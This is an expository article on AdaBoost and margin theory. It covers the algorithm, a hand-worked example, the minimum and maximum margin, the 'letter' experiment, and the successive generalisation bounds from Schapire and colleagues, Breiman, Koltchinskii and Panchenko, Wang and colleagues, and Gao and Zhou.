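# AdaBoost and the Maximum Margin: Why It Falls Short, and What Margin Bounds Say About Boosting's Generalisation

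## AdaBoost, the margin and the puzzle of falling test error

AdaBoost (short for "adaptive boosting") is a machine-learning algorithm for classification, which means assigning labels such as "spam" or "not spam" to objects such as emails. It runs a simpler learning algorithm many times and combines the resulting classifiers by a vote, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced it in 1995, and it became the first boosting algorithm in wide practical use. Early users soon noticed that the combined classifier often kept improving on new data long after it had stopped making mistakes on its training data, which the theory of the time did not explain. The best-known explanation is based on the margin, which measures how decisively the vote favours the correct label. Since the late 1990s, researchers have debated how much the margin explains and whether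 AdaBoost makes margins as large as possible.

Boosting predates AdaBoost. Schapire (2002) recounts in *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* that Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant first asked whether a learning algorithm that does only slightly better than guessing can always be turned into an arbitrarily accurate one. Schapire answered yes in 1989 with the first efficient construction, and Freund found a much faster one a year later. Both algorithms required knowing in advance how much better than guessing the simple classifiers would be. AdaBoost measures this as it runs, which is why it is called "adaptive".

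### Base classifiers and their edge

A training set consists of n examples (x, y), where x is the object and y is its label, +1 or −1. A classifier's training error is the fraction of these examples that it gets wrong, and its test error is the fraction it gets wrong among examples not used in training. Theorems usually concern the generalisation error, which is the probability of a mistake on a new example from the same source. The test error is an estimate of this probability. Both assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from one fixed, unknown distribution.

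AdaBoost combines simple classifiers, called base classifiers, each of which outputs +1 or −1 for every x. Schapire gives the example of a rule that labels an email as spam if it contains "buy now". This rule misses most spam but is still more accurate than random guessing. In experiments the base classifiers are often decision trees, which classify an example through a sequence of yes-or-no tests, or decision stumps, trees with a single test.

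The weak learner is the algorithm that finds base classifiers. It takes the training set and a weight for each example, and looks for a base classifier with a small weighted error ε, which is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong. A learner that cannot handle weights directly can train on a random sample in which heavier examples appear more often. The edge r of a base classifier is its weighted accuracy minus its weighted error, so r = 1 − 2ε. A coin toss has edge 0 on average and a perfect classifier has edge 1. Much of the theory assumes that the weak learner has an advantage γ > 0, meaning that for any example weights it finds a base classifier with weighted error at most 1/2 − γ, and therefore edge at least 2γ.

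### The algorithm

AdaBoost keeps two kinds of weights. The example weights D(1), …, D(n) are non-negative, sum to 1 and change every round. Each base classifier also has a vote weight, which is fixed once its round is over. Freund and Schapire (1997) gave the original version in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*. With labels +1 and −1, it runs as follows.

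1. Set all example weights equal: D₁(i) = 1/n.
2. In round t, pass the weighted training set to the weak learner, which returns a base classifier hₜ.
3. Compute the weighted error εₜ of hₜ and its edge rₜ = 1 − 2εₜ.
4. Give hₜ the vote weight αₜ = ½ ln((1 − εₜ)/εₜ), which is the same as ½ ln((1 + rₜ)/(1 − rₜ)).
5. Multiply the weight of each example that hₜ gets wrong by exp(αₜ), and the weight of each example it gets right by exp(−αₜ). Divide all the weights by their sum Zₜ so that they again add up to 1.
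6. After T rounds, output the sign of f(x) = (α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x)) / (α₁ + … + α_T).

AdaBoost outputs a voting classifier, which is the sign of a weighted average f of base classifiers. The weights are non-negative and normalised to sum to 1. Before normalisation, a base classifier with error 0.4 gets a weight of about 0.20, one with error 0.1 gets about 1.10, and one with error 1/2 gets 0.

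*The Dynamics of AdaBoost* (Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire, 2004) studies the algorithm's long-run behaviour using a simpler form of step 5. This form divides the weight of each correctly classified example by 1 + rₜ and that of each misclassified example by 1 − rₜ. Before the update, the correctly classified examples have total weight (1 + rₜ)/2 and the misclassified ones (1 − rₜ)/2, so each group has total weight 1/2 afterwards. The classifier hₜ therefore has error 1/2 and edge 0 on the new weights. A weak learner that always returns a classifier with positive edge cannot return the same one twice in a row.

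AdaBoost leaves the choice of weak learner open. If the weak learner returns a base classifier with the largest available edge in every round, the procedure is called optimal or exhaustive AdaBoost. Practical tree-growing programs do not guarantee this, and some of the results on margins depend on whether this condition holds.

Freund and Schapire proved that the training error falls fast. Let F be the vote total before the division in step 6. Every misclassified example has yF(x) ≤ 0, so exp(−yF(x)) is at least 1 there, and the training error is at most the average of exp(−yF(x)) over the training set. This average is the exponential loss, and working back through step 5 shows that it equals the product Z₁Z₂⋯Z_T. Each factor is Zₜ = εₜ exp(αₜ) + (1 − εₜ) exp(−αₜ). The vote weight in step 4 is precisely the value of αₜ that makes this factor smallest, and it brings Zₜ down to √(1 − rₜ²).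 If every edge is at least 2γ, then

training error ≤ (1 − 4γ²)^(T/2) ≤ exp(−2γ²T).

The training error is a multiple of 1/n, so it must be zero once this bound drops below 1/n, which happens after about ln(n)/(2γ²) rounds. For 1,000 examples and an advantage of 0.1, that is 346 rounds.

### Two rounds by hand

The smallest interesting case, from Rudin and colleagues, has three examples and three base classifiers. Classifier A misclassifies only example 1, B only example 2, and C only example 3.

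In round 1 each example has weight 1/3, so all three classifiers tie, with error 1/3 and edge 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. We choose A, which gets vote weight ½ ln 2, about 0.35. The weight of example 1, which A misclassifies, rises from 1/3 to (1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 1/2. The weights of examples 2 and 3 each fall from 1/3 to (1/3)/(1 + 1/3) = 1/4.

In round 2 the edge of A is 0, as it must be. B and C are each wrong on one example of weight 1/4, so they tie with an edge of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. If we choose B, its vote weight is ½ ln 3, about 0.55. The weight of example 2 then rises to (1/4)/(1 − 1/2) = 1/2, while the weight of example 1 falls to (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3 and that of example 3 to (1/4)/(3/2) = 1/6. On these weights C alone has the largest edge, 2/3, so it is chosen in round 3.

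| Round | Weight of example 1 | Weight of example 2 | Weight of example 3 | Choice | Edge | Vote weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | A | 1/3 | ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | B | 1/2 | ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.55 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | C | 2/3 | ½ ln 5 ≈ 0.80 |

### Margins

The margin of an example (x, y) is y f(x), the share of the vote for the correct label minus the share against it. It lies between −1 and 1 and is positive exactly when the vote is correct. After two rounds of the example above, A holds about 39% of the vote and B about 61%. A is wrong on example 1 and B is right, so its margin is 0.23. The reverse is true of example 2, so its margin is −0.23 and the vote misclassifies it. Both classifiers are right on example 3, whose margin is 1. The third round gives C about 47% of the vote and changes the margins to 0.59, 0.35 and 0.05, respectively. The training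 error is now zero, but the vote on example 3, which was unanimous, is now very narrow.

The minimum margin is the smallest margin in the training set, here 0.05 after three rounds. The training examples that attain it are the support vectors. The margin distribution is more informative than the minimum margin because it gives, for each threshold θ, the fraction of training examples whose margin is at most θ. Its value at θ = 0 is the training error, if a tied vote counts as a mistake. Two voting classifiers can both have zero training error but very different margin distributions.

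Margins also determine the example weights. Applying step 5 repeatedly shows that the weight of an example after t rounds is proportional to exp(−(α₁ + … + αₜ) × its margin). The example with the smallest margin always carries the most weight, even if the vote already gets it right. So after the training error reaches zero, new base classifiers still make mistakes on the weighted data, and the updates still shift weight towards examples that the vote gets right only narrowly.

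### The matrix M and the maximum margin

How large could the minimum margin be, if one were free to choose the vote weights? The answer depends on the training set and the available base classifiers only through a table M of +1s and −1s. It has a row for each training example and a column for each base classifier, and the entry Mᵢⱼ is +1 if classifier j is right on example i and −1 if it is wrong. In the three-example case:

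| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Example 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Example 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Even an infinite collection of base classifiers gives finitely many different columns, since there are only 2ⁿ ways to be right or wrong on n examples. Strictly, the table should also contain each classifier's negation, but AdaBoost would never select those here.

Margins and edges are both weighted averages over this table. Given vote weights w, the margin of example i is the weighted average of row i, Σⱼ Mᵢⱼwⱼ. Given example weights D, the edge of classifier j is the weighted average of column j, Σᵢ D(i)Mᵢⱼ. For any w and D, we can average the whole table using both sets of weights. The result is a D-weighted average of the margins, so it is at least the minimum margin. It is also a w-weighted average of the edges, so it is at most the largest edge. Hence, for every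 weighting of the examples, no vote can have a minimum margin greater than the largest edge.

John von Neumann's min-max theorem, a founding result of game theory, closes the gap. It concerns games in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and one player's gain is the other's loss. If both may randomise, the most that the column player can secure equals the least to which the row player can hold them. Applied to M, with D as the row player's random choice and w as the column player's, it gives

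ρ = max over w of minᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼwⱼ = min over D of maxⱼ Σᵢ D(i)Mᵢⱼ.

The left-hand expression is the maximum margin ρ, the largest minimum margin that any weighted vote of the available base classifiers can achieve on the training set. The right-hand expression is the largest edge that any base classifier has under the least favourable weighting of the examples. In the three-example case, an equal vote gives every example a margin of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and equal example weights give every classifier an edge of 1/3. The two values are equal, so ρ = 1/3.

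It follows that if the weak learner has advantage γ on every weighting, then ρ is at least 2γ, so some vote gives every training example a margin of at least 2γ. It also follows that optimal AdaBoost finds an edge of at least ρ in every round, as the edges 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 above illustrate. Neither fact implies that AdaBoost's own vote attains ρ. After three rounds, its minimum margin was only 0.05, although 1/3 was possible. Rudin and colleagues proved that the minimum margin rises to 1/3 in this case as the rounds continue, but that in other cases AdaBoost ends up with a margin below the maximum.

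### A bound that grows with every round

A classifier can reach a low training error by memorising the examples, so classical learning theory weighs fit against complexity. It usually measures complexity by the VC dimension d (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, stumps that compare one number with a threshold and can assign +1 to either side have a VC dimension of 2, because they can label two points in all four ways but cannot label three points in a row +1, −1, +1. The larger d is relative to n, the weaker a good fit to the training set is as evidence of low test error.

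Freund and Schapire applied this theory to the vote as a whole. If the base classifiers come from a class of VC dimension d ≥ 2, then weighted votes of T of them form a class of VC dimension at most 2(d + 1)(T + 1) log₂(e(T + 1)), where e is the base of the natural logarithm. Combined with Vapnik's general theorem, this yields, with high probability over the draw of the training set,

generalisation error ≤ training error + a term of order √(Td/n),

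up to logarithmic factors. The first term shrinks quickly with T and the second keeps growing, so the bound falls for a while and then rises. This is the standard picture of overfitting, in which a classifier comes to fit the accidents of its training set. Freund and Schapire accordingly discussed how to choose a stopping point, either by minimising the bound or by checking the error on examples held back from training.

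Voting can overfit even when the base classifiers are very simple, although one might expect an average to be smoother than its parts. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) gives an example. Each base classifier is either constant or gives one label at a single point and the opposite label everywhere else. For each training example, the vote includes the classifier that is correct at that point and gives the opposite label elsewhere, plus a constant classifier that always gives that example's label. The combined vote is correct on the whole training set, whatever its labels, but at any new point the votes cancel exactly, so it makes no prediction there. The bound's warning about overfitting is therefore reasonable in principle.

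However, the 1997 paper that contains the bound also reports that AdaBoost tended not to overfit in first experiments. On many problems, the error on new data was still falling, or at least not rising, after hundreds of rounds. Harris Drucker and Corinna Cortes, Ross Quinlan and Leo Breiman all observed the same thing. Schapire acknowledges that boosting sometimes does overfit, and Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, note cases where the test error rises slowly after an extremely large number of rounds.

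### The "letter" experiment

The standard demonstration comes from Schapire and colleagues. Their "letter" dataset contains 20,000 images of capital letters in 20 fonts, each randomly distorted and reduced to 16 numerical features. They trained on 16,000 images and tested on the other 4,000, using C4.5, Quinlan's decision-tree program, as the weak learner. For comparison, they ran bagging, Breiman's method of growing each tree on a random resample of the training set and giving all trees an equal vote.

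| Classifier | Test error |
|---|---|
| One C4.5 tree | 13.8% |
| Bagging, 1,000 trees | 6.6% |
| AdaBoost, 5 trees (training error already zero) | 8.4% |
| AdaBoost, 1,000 trees | 3.1% |

After five rounds, AdaBoost made no mistakes on the training set. Over the next 995 rounds, its mistakes on the 4,000 test images fell from roughly 336 to 124, and adding trees never did lasting harm. The final classifier contained more than two million tree nodes. Between round 5 and round 1,000, the complexity term √(Td/n) grows by a factor of about 14. With 16,000 examples and 1,000 rounds, even a base class of VC dimension 16 would bring that term to 1, so the bound would rule nothing out, and trees with some two thousand nodes each are far more complex than that. The comparison is loose because the bound is for two labels and this problem has 26. Schapire and colleagues plotted a single run, but a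 drop of more than five percentage points on a test set this size is much too large to be sampling noise.

The bound still holds, since an upper bound can be too high without being false. But it does not explain why test error falls after round 5. Training error stays at zero from then on, so the bound only rises as the vote grows. The 5-tree vote fits the training set as well as the 1,000-tree vote and is about 200 times smaller, yet it makes nearly three times as many mistakes on new images.

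The margins, however, do change after round 5. With 26 labels, the margin of an example is the vote share of the correct letter minus the largest share of any single wrong letter. About 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5 at round 5, and none did by round 100. The trade-off was that AdaBoost's largest margins ended well below 1, whereas bagging left as many as half of the examples with a unanimous vote. But bagging also left far more examples with margins near zero, and its test error was more than twice as high.

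Schapire and colleagues attributed the fall in test error to small margins getting larger. The curves alone cannot establish this, since each extra round also changes the classifier in other ways. They also relied on a theorem that bounds the generalisation error in terms of the margin distribution, with no dependence on the number of rounds.

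## The first proof that margins bound test error

Let H be the set of base classifiers that the weak learner can return, and suppose first that H is finite, with |H| members. Schapire and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every voting classifier made from members of H satisfies, for every θ > 0,

generalisation error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most θ) + O(√((ln n · ln|H| / θ² + ln(1/δ)) / n)).

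Here O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of", and δ is the accepted risk of drawing a training set so unrepresentative that the bound fails. Many classes of base classifiers are infinite, since a stump may put its threshold at any real number. For a class of VC dimension d, with n ≥ d ≥ 1, a second theorem gives

generalisation error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most θ) + O(√((d · ln²(n/d) / θ² + ln(1/δ)) / n)).

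The first term is the value of the margin distribution at θ, which can only grow as θ grows. The second, the complexity term, shrinks as θ grows. Neither contains the number of rounds T. *COS 511* (Schapire and Ho, 2014), notes from Schapire's machine-learning course at Princeton, compares the new bound with the older one. Up to logarithmic factors, √(Td/n) becomes √(d/(θ²n)), so 1/θ² replaces T. If every training example has a margin above 1/2, then θ can be set to 1/2, which makes 1/θ² equal to 4 whether the vote has 100 members or 1,000. In the "letter" experiment all margins had passed 1/2 by round 100, so on this account the later rounds did not loosen the bound.

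The guarantee holds for all votes and all thresholds θ at once, so one can train a classifier, look at its margins, and then pick the θ that minimises the sum of the two terms. The theorems apply equally to AdaBoost, to bagging and to weights chosen by hand, so they explain AdaBoost's success only in combination with a separate claim, that AdaBoost produces large margins.

### Replacing the vote with a poll

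The proof treats the voting classifier as an electorate and replaces it with a small random sample of its members, which Schapire and Dong (2006), in *COS 511*, call a survey of the voters. If a candidate wins an election by fifty percentage points, a random poll of a hundred voters will almost certainly show who won, and the size of the electorate hardly matters. A close election needs a larger poll. The argument below follows the 1998 paper. Schapire and Katuna (2008), in *COS 511*, work through a nearly identical version lemma by lemma.

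Any voting classifier outputs the sign of a weighted average f of its base classifiers. Suppose we draw N base classifiers independently, with replacement, picking each with probability equal to its vote weight in f. Let g be the unweighted average of the N draws. For a given x, each draw outputs +1 or −1 with expected value f(x), so the expected value of g(x) is also f(x).

The next step is to limit how far g strays from f. The Chernoff bound, here in a form due to Wassily Hoeffding, says that the average of N independent draws of ±1 exceeds its expected value by more than θ/2 with probability at most exp(−Nθ²/8). For θ = 1/2 and N = 106, this is 3.6%. Now consider a new example that f gets wrong. Its margin under f is at most 0, so its margin under g exceeds θ/2 with probability at most exp(−Nθ²/8). This holds for each example separately and hence on average over all new examples, which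 gives

generalisation error of f ≤ (average over g of the probability that a new example has margin at most θ/2 under g) + exp(−Nθ²/8).

The problem has now moved from f to g, which is a gain because there are far fewer possible g's. The vote weights in f can take infinitely many values, whereas N draws from H can produce at most |H|^N different averages. Fix one such average and one threshold before seeing any data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the fraction of training examples with margin at most θ/2 under g falls short of the true probability by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2ε²n). A margin under g can take only N + 1 values, so N + 1 thresholds are enough. The union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances, then limits the probability of a failure anywhere to

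(N + 1) · |H|^N · exp(−2ε²n).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln((N + 1)|H|^N / δ) / (2n)). The union bound also lets us choose f after seeing the training data, as AdaBoost does, because it covers every g that could be drawn from any f the algorithm might choose.

It remains to return from g to f on the training set. If a training example has a margin above θ under f, then its margin under g drops to θ/2 or lower with probability at most exp(−Nθ²/8). So, on average over g, the fraction of training examples with margin at most θ/2 under g is no more than the fraction with margin at most θ under f, plus exp(−Nθ²/8). Chaining the inequalities together gives

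generalisation error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most θ) + 2 exp(−Nθ²/8) + √(ln(N(N + 1)²|H|^N / δ) / (2n)).

The extra factor N(N + 1) in the logarithm comes from splitting the risk δ among all possible poll sizes, with δ/(N(N + 1)) for each N. These shares add up to δ, so the inequality holds for every N at once, and N may depend on θ.

A larger poll follows f more closely, which shrinks the second term, but there are more possible large polls, which increases the third. Schapire and colleagues took N = (4/θ²) ln(n/ln|H|), rounded up. The second term is then at most 2√(ln|H|/n), and for large n the third is close to √(2 ln n · ln|H| / (θ²n)), as the theorem requires. The poll size depends only on θ, n and |H|, so T, the number of classifiers in the original vote, does not appear in the result.

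For an infinite class, only the counting changes. A class of VC dimension d can label n points in at most (en/d)^d ways, so averages of N of its members can produce at most (en/d)^(dN) patterns on those points. In effect, d ln(en/d) replaces ln|H|. Multiplying this by the logarithm already in N gives the squared logarithm in the second theorem.

Schapire and Ho give a different proof, without polling, that uses Rademacher complexity. This is measured by assigning the n training examples random labels by coin toss, finding the function in the class that correlates best with those labels, and averaging this best correlation over many sets of tosses. The correlation of a weighted average of base classifiers is the weighted average of its members' correlations, so it cannot exceed that of its best member. The set of all votes therefore has the same Rademacher complexity as H.

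The sign of a vote can fit labels that no single base classifier fits, and this added complexity enters in the step from f to its sign. Counting mistakes requires a function that jumps from 1 to 0 as the margin passes zero, so tiny differences in f can change the prediction. Schapire and Ho replace this function with a ramp that falls from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin θ. The ramp's slope has magnitude 1/θ, which multiplies the complexity by at most 1/θ. This second argument gives the same bound as the poll, up to logarithmic factors.

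### Occam's razor for a vote that lies close to a simple one

In learning theory, Occam's razor has a precise meaning. If a rule comes from a small set fixed in advance and fits many examples, the fit is unlikely to be luck, because the set contains few rules that could have fit by chance. A vote of 1,000 trees does not come from a small set, so its low test error seems to violate the principle. Schapire and colleagues answered that the vote need not be simple as long as it is close to something simple. When most training examples have large margins, small changes to the vote weights leave most predictions unchanged, so a vote of far fewer trees can predict almost the same labels as the full one.

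One can measure the simplicity in bits. Naming one of a million base classifiers takes about 20 bits, so naming the members of a 1,000-classifier vote takes nearly 20,000, not counting the vote weights. The labels of 10,000 training examples take only 10,000 bits to write down, so the vote has enough bits to encode them all. For 10,000 examples and margins above 1/2, however, the poll has only 106 members and can be described in about 2,100 bits, which is in general too few to reproduce 10,000 arbitrary labels.

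The same reasoning applies to the vote described earlier, which can fit any labels by giving each training point its own base classifier. Schapire and colleagues noted that this vote classifies every training example correctly, but with a margin of only order 1/n. A poll would need on the order of n² ln n members to detect so narrow a majority, far more than the number of examples, so no simple vote approximates this one. The complexity term is then much larger than 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, which is appropriate because the vote makes no useful predictions on new points. A bound that depended only on training error and the complexity of a single base classifier would be false for this vote.

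### Earlier margin bounds

The idea of using margins to predict test error came from Vapnik. He worked with Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and later Cortes on classifiers that separate two classes by a flat surface placed as far as possible from the nearest training examples, a method that became the support-vector machine. Vapnik showed that if all examples lie in a ball of radius 1, the linear classifiers with margin at least θ have a VC dimension of at most about 1/θ², regardless of the number of dimensions. A voting classifier is also linear, in a space with one coordinate for each base classifier's output, but boosting divides the margin by the sum of the weights, whereas a support-vector machine divides it by their Euclidean length.

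Peter Bartlett, who co-wrote the 1998 paper, had already proved a closely related theorem for neural networks. In *For Valid Generalization, the Size of the Weights Is More Important…* (1996), he observed that networks often did well with far fewer training examples than weights, which bounds based on VC dimension could not explain. His bound counts the training examples that a network does not get "distinctly correct", meaning those on which its output has the wrong sign or is too close to zero. The complexity term then depends on the total size of the weights at each unit and needs no limit on the number of units.

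A voting classifier is a network of this kind, with output weights that sum to 1, so Bartlett's result implies a slightly weaker version of the finite-class theorem. Part of his proof resembles the poll, because it uses a lemma, attributed to Bernard Maurey, that the average of a few members of a set can approximate any weighted average of the whole set.

Bartlett also explained that if a learning algorithm and its error estimate use only the proportion of training examples that a classifier gets wrong, then for some data distributions nobody can improve the classical complexity term by more than logarithmic factors. Margins provide additional information from the same training set that makes a smaller complexity term possible.

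### What the bound gives in numbers

Suppose there are a million base classifiers, θ = 1/2 and δ = 0.01. The inequality at the end of the polling proof then gives the following values.

| | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Poll size N | 106 | 180 |
| Polling error, 2 exp(−Nθ²/8) | 0.0729 | 0.0072 |
| Cost of covering all polls (the square root) | 0.2723 | 0.0354 |
| Sum | 0.3452 | 0.0426 |
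| Large-n approximation, √(2 ln n · ln\|H\| / (θ²n)) | 0.3191 | 0.0391 |

So with 10,000 examples, even a vote whose training margins all exceed 1/2 is only guaranteed an error of at most about 35%, compared with 50% for coin tossing. With a million examples, the limit is about 4%. The guarantee weakens in proportion as the margin θ shrinks. At θ = 1/8, the approximation gives 1.28 for 10,000 examples, which guarantees nothing, since error cannot exceed 1, and 0.16 for a million.

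Real trees are more complex than the table assumes. The "letter" trees have about 2,000 nodes each, and counting only the possible branching shapes of such a tree, without the tests at its nodes, already puts ln|H| near 1,400 instead of 14. With 16,000 examples and θ = 1/2, the complexity term is then about 2.6, while the actual test error was 3.1%. (The comparison is again loose because there are 26 labels.) Like the older bound, the margin bound is therefore above 1 here and gives no information about the test error.

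Schapire and colleagues themselves wrote that the bounds become meaningful only with training sets of tens of thousands of examples, that they are "still very loose", and that those for infinite classes are looser still. They claimed to offer a qualitative explanation of the shape of the learning curves. Schapire and Dong similarly conclude that the bound means little unless n is very large, but that it does predict an absence of overfitting. Unlike the older bound, the margin bound can fall after the training error reaches zero, as the test error did in the "letter" experiment.

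That is weaker support than a numerical prediction would be. An upper bound can fall without the error falling, and the classifier with the smaller bound may have the larger error. Schapire and colleagues acknowledged that some other quantity might predict test error better than the margin distribution does. They also doubted that a perfect theory was possible, because a theorem that covers every data distribution and every weak learner cannot exploit the structure of a particular problem. Later work has tightened the complexity term. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) and *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (2026) prove bounds that match known lower bounds up to constant factors.

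The complexity of the base classifiers also affects any comparison of margins. The finite-class term depends on ln|H|/θ², so a class whose ln|H| is a hundred times larger than another's needs margins ten times larger for the same guarantee. When Schapire and colleagues boosted stumps, the margins stayed small, but they presumed that this did little harm because stumps are much simpler than full trees. They also warned that tree size can vary greatly between voting methods, in which case margin distributions alone may not show which method will predict better.

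### Choosing θ, and why the minimum margin is not enough

An invented example shows how the two terms trade off. Vote A has a margin of 0.05 on 1% of its training examples, 0.3 on another 4%, and 0.6 on the remaining 95%. Raising θ shrinks the complexity term, and the fraction of examples counted grows only when θ reaches one of these margins, so the only thresholds worth considering are those just below the three values. The table shows the sum of that fraction and the large-n approximation of the complexity term, again with a million base classifiers.

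| θ just below | Fraction of examples with margin at most θ | Bound, n = 10,000 | Bound, n = 1,000,000 | Bound, n = 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 3.19 | 0.391 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.075 | 0.011 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.083 | 0.050 |

With a million examples, the best choice is to count the 1% of examples with the lowest margins as mistakes and set θ just below 0.3. This lowers the bound from 39% to 7.5%. With only 10,000 examples, the complexity term dominates, so it is better to count 5% of the examples as mistakes, which allows a larger θ. The threshold just below the minimum margin is the best of the three only when there is so much data that the complexity term hardly matters.

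Vote B has a margin of exactly 0.1 on every training example, so its minimum margin is twice that of vote A. Yet with a million examples its bound is 0.195, more than two and a half times the bound for vote A, because thresholds above 0.1 give it no useful bound. An algorithm that raised the minimum margin from 0.05 to 0.1 by pulling all the other margins down to 0.1 would make this guarantee much worse. The order would reverse only with an enormous sample. At 10 billion examples, the bound is about 0.0025 for vote B and 0.005 for vote A.

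A single example can also change the minimum margin greatly. Suppose that one of a million training examples has the wrong label and that vote A gives it a margin of −0.2. The minimum margin is now negative, and a guarantee that required every training margin to exceed some positive θ would no longer apply. But the fraction of examples with margin at most 0.3, and therefore the bound, changes by at most one in a million. Raising margins that are already well above the best θ does not improve the bound, so the many unanimous votes that bagging produced on the "letter" data do not make up for its many margins near zero.

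The theorem allows θ to be set just below the minimum margin, so its guarantee based on the whole margin distribution is never worse than one based on the minimum alone. *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (Gao and Zhou, 2010) compares this 1998 result with one that Breiman published a year later, which applies when every training margin exceeds θ. For fixed θ and |H|, Breiman's bound shrinks in proportion to ln n/n, while the 1998 complexity term shrinks only as √(ln n/n). Breiman's bound is therefore smaller for any vote with a positive minimum margin, provided the training set is large enough. Breiman cited it in casting doubt on the margin explanation, since it suggested that an algorithm built to maximise the minimum margin should have predicted better than AdaBoost.

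## Sharper bounds and the limits on any margin bound

Later margin bounds all depend on the same few quantities, so a short notation makes them easier to compare. Let p be the fraction of training examples with margin at most θ, and let

K = ln|H| / (θ²n).

K grows with the complexity of the base classifiers and shrinks as the margin or the training set grows. With a million base classifiers, θ = 1/2 and 10,000 examples, K is about 0.0055. If H is infinite and has VC dimension d, then d takes the place of ln|H|. The formulas below omit the terms in δ, except in the results on AdaBoost itself. In this notation, the 1998 theorem for finite classes is

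generalisation error ≤ p + O(√(K ln n)).

### Breiman's faster rate

In 1999 Breiman proved that if every training margin exceeds θ, so that p = 0, then

generalisation error ≤ O(K ln n).

Apart from constants, this is the square of the 1998 bound. Where the older theorem gives 0.1, Breiman's gives something like 0.01.

The gain is possible because a sample gives a more precise estimate of a rare event's frequency than of a common one's. If none of 1,000 examples has some property, one can be 99% confident that its true frequency is below 0.46%. If half of them have it, one can be 99% confident only that the true frequency is below about 53.7%, which is 3.7 percentage points above the observed frequency. With n examples, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n when no example has the property, but only in proportion to 1/√n when about half of them do.

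The polling proof can use this if the poll is large enough. When all margins exceed θ, a poll of somewhat more than (8/θ²) ln n members is unlikely to give any of the n training examples a margin of θ/2 or less. The true frequency of such margins is then at most about the logarithm of the number of possible polls divided by n, which for a poll of N members is N ln|H|/n. This is of order K ln n. Gao and Zhou give a proof along these lines.

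The constants matter in practice. Breiman's theorem bounds the error by R(ln(2n) + ln(1/R) + 1) + ln(|H|/δ)/n, where R = 32 ln(2|H|)/(θ²n), provided that θ > 4√(2/|H|) and R ≤ 2n. For a million base classifiers, θ = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, this bound compares with the 1998 inequality as follows.

| n | 1998 bound | Breiman's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.345 | 2.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0049 | 0.0006 |

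Breiman's bound becomes the smaller of the two only at about a million examples, but from there its advantage grows quickly.

The minimum margin is the only margin that appears in this theorem. According to Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011), in *A Refined Margin Analysis for Boosting Algorithms via Equilibrium Margin*, Breiman argued that if the 1998 bound implied that the margin distribution matters, his sharper bound implied more strongly that the minimum margin does. His algorithm, arc-gv, raised the minimum margin but predicted worse than AdaBoost, which he took as evidence against the whole margin explanation.

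Breiman's theorem proves that a large minimum margin is enough for a good guarantee, but the other margins may still matter, because a bound that also used them might be smaller.

### Bounds that use the whole distribution

Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*, removed the logarithm from the 1998 bound:

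generalisation error ≤ p + O(√K).

In the polling proof, the factor ln n comes from the size of the poll. Koltchinskii and Panchenko needed no poll because they combined a ramp function with Rademacher complexity, as in the alternative proof described earlier. They also showed that, for general classes of real-valued functions, the factor 1/θ that multiplies the complexity cannot be replaced by one that grows more slowly as θ shrinks.

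For very simple base classifiers, a refinement of their method gives rates between those of the 1998 and 1999 bounds. If H has VC dimension 2 and every training margin is at least θ, their bound shrinks in proportion to 1/(θn)^(2/3). As the dimension grows, the rate slows towards 1/(θ√n). Their theorem does not specify the constant in front, which makes the bound hard to compare with Breiman's. In their experiments with AdaBoost, setting the constant to 1 worked well and improved on earlier bounds.

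Wang and colleagues therefore proved a bound with explicit constants. For each fraction q, let θ(q) be the largest threshold that leaves at most a fraction q of the training margins below it. Their bound is

generalisation error ≤ ln|H|/n + the minimum over q of D⁻¹(q, u(q)),

where u(q) = (1/n) [(8/θ(q)²) ln(2n²/ln|H|) ln(2|H|) + 2 ln|H| + ln(n/δ)], which is of order K ln n at the threshold θ(q). The function D is the relative entropy, D(q‖r) = q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)). It measures how surprising an observed frequency q would be if the true frequency were r. D⁻¹(q, u) is the value of r above q at which this surprise reaches u, so it is the highest true frequency still compatible with the data.

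At q = 0 this value is 1 − exp(−u), or about u, which is Breiman's rate. When q is well above 0 and u is small, it is about q + √(2q(1 − q)u), which has the form of the 1998 bound. Wang and colleagues call θ(q) at the best q the equilibrium margin. It equals the minimum margin only when the best q is 0. They proved that their bound is smaller than Breiman's whenever the conditions of his theorem hold. A vote with a larger equilibrium margin than another, and a smaller fraction of examples below that margin, has a bound at least as good as the other's.

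Gao and Zhou, in the final version of their paper (2013), obtained a simpler formula from exactly the quantities in the 1998 theorem:

generalisation error ≤ p + O(√(pK ln n) + K ln n).

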